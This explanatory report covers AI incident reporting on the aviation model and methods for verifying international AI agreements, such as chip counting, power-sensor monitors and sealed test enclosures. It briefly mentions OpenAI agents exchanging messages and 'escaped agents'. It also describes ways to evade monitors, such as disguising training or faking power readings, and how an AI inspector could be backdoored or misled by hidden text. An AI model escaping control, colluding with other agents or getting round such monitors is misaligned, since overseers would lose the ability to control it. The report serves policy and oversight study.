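Aviation has dealt with people's fear of being punished for reporting incidents by having one organisation collect reports and another punish. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake. Their company warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the airline whose aircraft crashed.

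The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System soon afterwards. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

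An AI version could receive reports of near misses from staff as well as companies. An engineer who saw OpenAI's agents exchanging messages in May could have described the behaviour to an outside body without accusing anyone of negligence. Other developers could then have looked for it in their own tests. Staff would need a legal right to make such reports, because OpenAI has dismissed researchers it accused of mishandling sensitive information.

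Anonymity is harder to preserve in AI than in aviation, because there are many airlines but only a few frontier developers. Anyone in the industry might recognise the company from a description of its model or data centre. Aviation reports also mostly concern honest mistakes, which no attacker is trying to repeat. An AI reporting body would therefore have to publish less than NASA does about aviation incidents, and send technical warnings only to organisations that could act on them.

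The aviation system also suggests a limit on leniency. It protects people who promptly report their own mistakes, and the same protection would suit an engineer who misjudged an alarm. But a company that knows its model has broken into someone else's computers should still have to tell the victim at once, and should face a penalty if it waits a month.

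## Can a project show a rival that it is safe without exposing itself?

Confidential incident reports depend on some trust between sender and recipient. A rival government has little reason to believe such a report and would want to check for itself. The project would have to allow this without exposing anything the rival could steal or attack. Confidentiality-preserving verification means checking a claim about a project without learning the secrets behind it. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this for AI but have built few of them.

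In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report for MIRI, Scher and Thiergart (2024) focus on three claims that a rival might want to check. An inspector who walked in and looked around would learn much more than whether those claims were true.

| Claim | What an ordinary inspection would also reveal | How to reveal less |
|---|---|---|
| We have this many AI chips, in these places | The layout, power supply and guards of each site | Cover sensitive equipment, or have chips report a rough location |
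| We kept to the agreed limit on training | Training code, data and methods | Seal the records and spot-check them, or watch the chips from outside |
| Our model passed the agreed tests | The model weights | Run the tests in an enclosure that releases only the result |

### What nuclear inspectors worked out

A country that dismantles a nuclear warhead may want to prove that the warhead is real, but ordinary measurements would reveal its design. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a solution based on the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

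An example with marbles shows how to prove a claim without revealing the information behind it. Suppose Ann has two cups of 30 marbles each and wants to prove to Ben that the numbers match without revealing them. She secretly puts 70 marbles in each of two buckets, and they agree that each bucket should end up with 100. Ben chooses which cup she empties into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. He finds 100 in both, so he learns that the cups matched but not how many marbles they held.

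If one cup had held only 20, Ann could have put 80 in one bucket to make up the difference. But half the time Ben would have sent that cup to the other bucket and counted 90 and 110. If they repeat the game ten times, she has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of cheating undetected.

In the nuclear version, inspectors fire neutrons through the warhead at a set of detectors. The host has secretly preloaded the detectors with the reverse of the pattern a genuine warhead makes, so a genuine warhead produces an even, uninformative total and a fake does not. The inspectors choose which detectors go with which warhead. Researchers at Princeton later tested a version of this on metal cubes.

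The method compares one object with another, so the inspectors still need a warhead they are sure is genuine. They might choose one at random from those on deployed missiles. Inspectors of AI systems have a harder time finding a reference, because training runs differ and a developer can replace one model with another in minutes.

### Counting the chips

A rival can take satellite images of a data centre without anyone's permission. The images show cooling equipment and power lines, and an analyst can estimate the number of chips from the power supply. The figures given earlier for Project Rainier come to 1.6 kilowatts per processor. At that rate, a 300-megawatt site would hold roughly 190,000 similar chips. This estimate could be badly wrong if the chips are different, and it does not show what they are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025),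 a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, treats satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods.

Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and leave cameras to make sure none are removed. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start doing this immediately. A host that fears sabotage would probably insist on managed access, in which it negotiates what the inspectors may see. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, lets a host cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers. An AI company could let inspectors read the serial numbers on its chips but not look at any screens, though they would still see how to get into the building.

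Inspectors could also check roughly where a chip is without entering the site. Servers in several places send the chip a message, and it signs each reply with a secret key. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres from the server. The inspectors may learn only the chip's general area. But anybody who extracted the key could answer from a different device while the chip was somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think chips would need better protection against tampering.

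### Checking a limit on training

A data centre can show that it kept to a limit by accounting for its chips' time. Suppose it has 10,000 chips, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and inspectors confirm that permitted work used 6.9 million of them. If a forbidden training run needs at least 2 million chip-hours, it cannot fit into the remaining 300,000. It could be spread over seven such months, though, so the inspectors have to add up the unexplained hours over time and across sites.

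They also have to confirm the permitted work without taking away the code and data. One way is to seal the records and check a sample later:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a snapshot of the model and keeps the code and data that it used between snapshots.
2. It calculates a hash of each item, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the original. The inspectors receive only the hashes, which do not let them reconstruct the items.
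3. Later the inspectors pick some of the intervals between snapshots at random.
4. A computing cluster that both sides trust repeats the training for those intervals and checks that each one leads to the next snapshot.

If 20 of 1,000 intervals are false, inspectors who repeat 100 of them have about an 88 per cent chance of catching at least one. The cluster is the weak point because it would briefly hold the developer's most valuable secrets, and Scher and Thiergart say a cluster that both sides trust would be hard to achieve. Baker and colleagues add that researchers still need tests for code and data designed to defeat the repeat runs.

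Sealed records show that the declared work took place, but they don't rule out other work in the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a dated hash of everything that enters or leaves the data centre. The developer would later have to show that its declared work accounts for all that traffic. The proposal does not cover whether the declared work was allowed.

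Cryptographic proofs could in principle remove the need to repeat a calculation, because they show that a computer did it correctly without revealing its inputs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) examines which hardware could make such proofs more efficient for AI. A developer can seal a finished model's weights once and reuse the seal for many proofs, but this doesn't work during full training, because the weights change at every step. The paper also notes that no published design seals data while it travels between chips.

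Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about preventing forbidden training than about detecting it. Chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while a chip that answers users' questions sends out only text. Inspectors could therefore let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but allow very little data in or out of the group. The group could still serve customers but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run. The inspectors would need access to the hardware but not to the code, which makes this one of the least intrusive methods for a developer worried about theft.

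### Reading a chip's power supply

Sensors on a power cable can also show what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the supply cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings, which covered 17 language models and 25 other kinds of computing. A program separated training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not seen. Training stands out because the chip briefly draws less power whenever it updates the model's weights.

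Gargiulo and Kulp also disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. Their program still detected at least 98 per cent of the disguised training once they added a rule for the disguise that was hardest to detect.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built a monitor that learns what permitted work looks like and flags everything else. Inspectors therefore don't need examples of forbidden work, or to predict how somebody will cheat. Kimpson collected 23.4 hours of recordings from an H200 GPU. On the test day, the monitor detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

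That false-alarm rate is low for one chip. If it held for each of 100,000 chips, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A single alarm is too little evidence to estimate the true rate. Inspectors could also combine signals from many chips, since a large training run uses them together. But nobody knows yet how well the method works at that scale.

Like the warhead test, the monitor depends on a trustworthy reference. If the inspectors forget to record one kind of permitted work, the monitor will raise so many alarms that they will notice the mistake. If the operator runs training while the inspectors record the reference, the monitor may raise no alarm for hidden training. Inspectors can test the monitor by running known training, but Kimpson found that this exposes only some faulty references.

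Both experiments used one chip, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million weights, far fewer than a frontier model. Kimpson cites a study that reached 98 per cent accuracy across nine types of chip, which suggests the signals may carry over to other hardware. But that study used the chips' own power readings, which Gargiulo and Kulp warn an operator could fake. Readings from an external sensor are harder to fake, but the sensor is more expensive to run because inspectors have to install it and probably stay on site to guard it.

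### Tests in a sealed enclosure

To test a developer's model, a rival normally needs access to it, which the developer will not want to give. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that runs only code both sides have approved and hides its memory even from the machine's owner. The developer loads the encrypted weights, and the rival loads the encrypted questions. A small program that both have inspected asks the model the questions and grades the answers. The processor signs a statement of which program it ran, and only the result leaves the environment.

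The rival also needs to know that the tested model is the one the developer uses. The enclosure can release a hash of the weights it tested, and inspectors can compare that with a hash of the weights in the data centre. This will not help if the developer is running a better model at a site the inspectors have never seen.

Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions to be available soon, because Nvidia's chips already have some of the necessary features. They doubted that existing chips could resist a well-funded state. They warned that the science of testing was still in its early stages, so a secure enclosure might produce reliable results from a poor test.

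Evidence that the model cannot do something dangerous would do more than a passed obedience test to reassure a rival that fears a powerful system under its enemy's control. The two sides would also have to limit the number of tests. A rival would learn little from one result, but if it could submit a new test every day, it would gradually learn the model's strengths and weaknesses.

### AI inspectors

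Hendrycks and colleagues suggest having an AI system inspect the project. It would read the project's code and commands on site and report only whether the project was building a forbidden model. They call the idea speculative but increasingly plausible. A human inspector might leak what they had read, or remember it years later, but the two sides could erase the AI inspector as soon as it reported.

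If using an AI as the inspector worked, it would remove the main obstacle in Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control, which is that inspectors learn more than whether a state is cheating. Scher and Thiergart see promise in the idea because an AI inspector could check complicated claims that simple sensors can't. But they say it would depend on favourable developments in AI.

Both sides would have to trust the same inspector. Whoever trained it could have planted a backdoor, and the data-poisoning experiments described earlier suggest that a small number of documents may be enough to do this. The host might also hide text in its files to mislead the inspector. The AI tools that reviewed the records of OpenAI's escaped agents were unreliable even though no hostile government was trying to mislead them.

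A corrupt inspector could hide secrets in the wording of a ten-page report, but would have almost no room to do so if it could only answer yes or no. But a verdict without an explanation is harder to challenge, and a wrongly accused host may have to show its code to clear its name.

### Hidden sites, tampered sensors and spies

Baker and colleagues combine six methods because each has weaknesses. Three involve hardware: security features built into chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They consider the six largely independent and think each could eventually verify an agreement by itself.

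Suppose each of the six methods has a 50 per cent chance of exposing a violation. If they really are independent, all six would miss a violation only 1 time in 64. But an undeclared site has none of the inspectors' devices or sensors, and its chips may lack the security features. That leaves only the three methods that rely on people, and all three would miss a violation 1 time in 8. Strict compartmentalisation would weaken those methods further.

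Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret buildings. Few companies can make advanced chips, so the supply is easier to watch. Inspectors would still have to find chips already sold, and smugglers could divert new ones. A developer might also spread a forbidden training run over several sites, so inspectors may have to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips.

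Inspection equipment can itself be an attacker's tool. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers as a severe problem for features built into chips. China and the United States would each have reason to suspect a chip that reports on its user if the other country made it. Separate devices are easier for both sides to examine. If inspectors bring ten identical sensors, the host can choose five to take apart and let the inspectors install the rest.

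Even a trustworthy sensor may collect too much information. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that attackers have used similar physical signals to recover a model's design and weights and to reconstruct users' text. But inspectors may not need such detailed signals. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one in every 256 measurements, their program worked nearly as well. A sensor designed to measure less often might therefore detect training while revealing less about the model, but neither experiment tested how much a spy could still learn from one.

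Proving what a data centre is doing also reveals where that work takes place. This does little harm if the address is already public, but more if the developer is hiding its main project among several similar sites. A rival could then use a sensor's report of training at one site to decide which to attack. The sensors could instead send their readings to a sealed computer that reported only whether the country as a whole had kept to its limit. But after an alarm, someone would have to reveal which site to investigate.

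### How soon could any of this work?

The methods vary greatly in how close they are to use.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Could start immediately | Inspectors see the building |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Need little preparation | Depend on what staff know and whether they will tell |
| Limits on data links between chips | Probably need only small changes to existing technology | Inspectors must keep checking the hardware |
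| Power sensors | Tested on single chips | Unproven in large data centres |
| Tests in a secure enclosure | Simple versions exist or are close | May not withstand a capable state |
| Sealed records with spot checks | Need a cluster that both sides trust | The cluster would be a target for spies |
| AI inspectors | Speculative | Both sides must trust the same AI system |

Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they examined need years of research before they can be used. One of the more promising is a secure processor next to each AI chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. In November 2024 they thought researchers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. In 2025 Baker and colleagues wrote that someone still had to design and manufacture devices of this kind, or find them among existing products.

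Governments do not have to wait for all this technology, because inspectors can make up for much of what is missing by getting closer to the chips. This is reasonable for two governments that mainly distrust each other's promises, but much less useful if one of them fears an attack, because the methods that are ready now are mostly the ones that reveal the most to inspectors.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

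*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September 2026 that the United States and China had held a first AI dialogue. Their presidents then agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and on setting up a channel for AI incidents. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

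Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent saying afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) says Xi called more generally for coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them.

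None of these announcements provides for counting chips, limiting training or testing each other's models. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the military agreement, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The agreement would be very hard to check because it concerns how armed forces use AI, where Vaynman and Volpe consider inspection least practical. For example, a camera used to count chips would not show whether a general thought about a recommendation before approving it.

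The exchange on testing is more relevant because two governments that understand each other's tests can more easily agree on one that they could later run in a secure enclosure. The incident channel could also prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if a project had an accident, although the government that received the warning could not independently check it. Barnett and Scher suggest that a credible promise of non-aggression might help states move from threats of sabotage to a verified agreement. Neither government has announced such a promise about AI projects.

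The dispute over chips could make verification harder. Export controls help inspectors by keeping advanced chips in fewer countries. But Bessent says China is ordering few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip it can buy under licence, because it is trying to build its own supply. If China succeeds, inspectors will also have to track chips from Chinese factories and find out whether sensors tested on an Nvidia chip work on a Chinese one.
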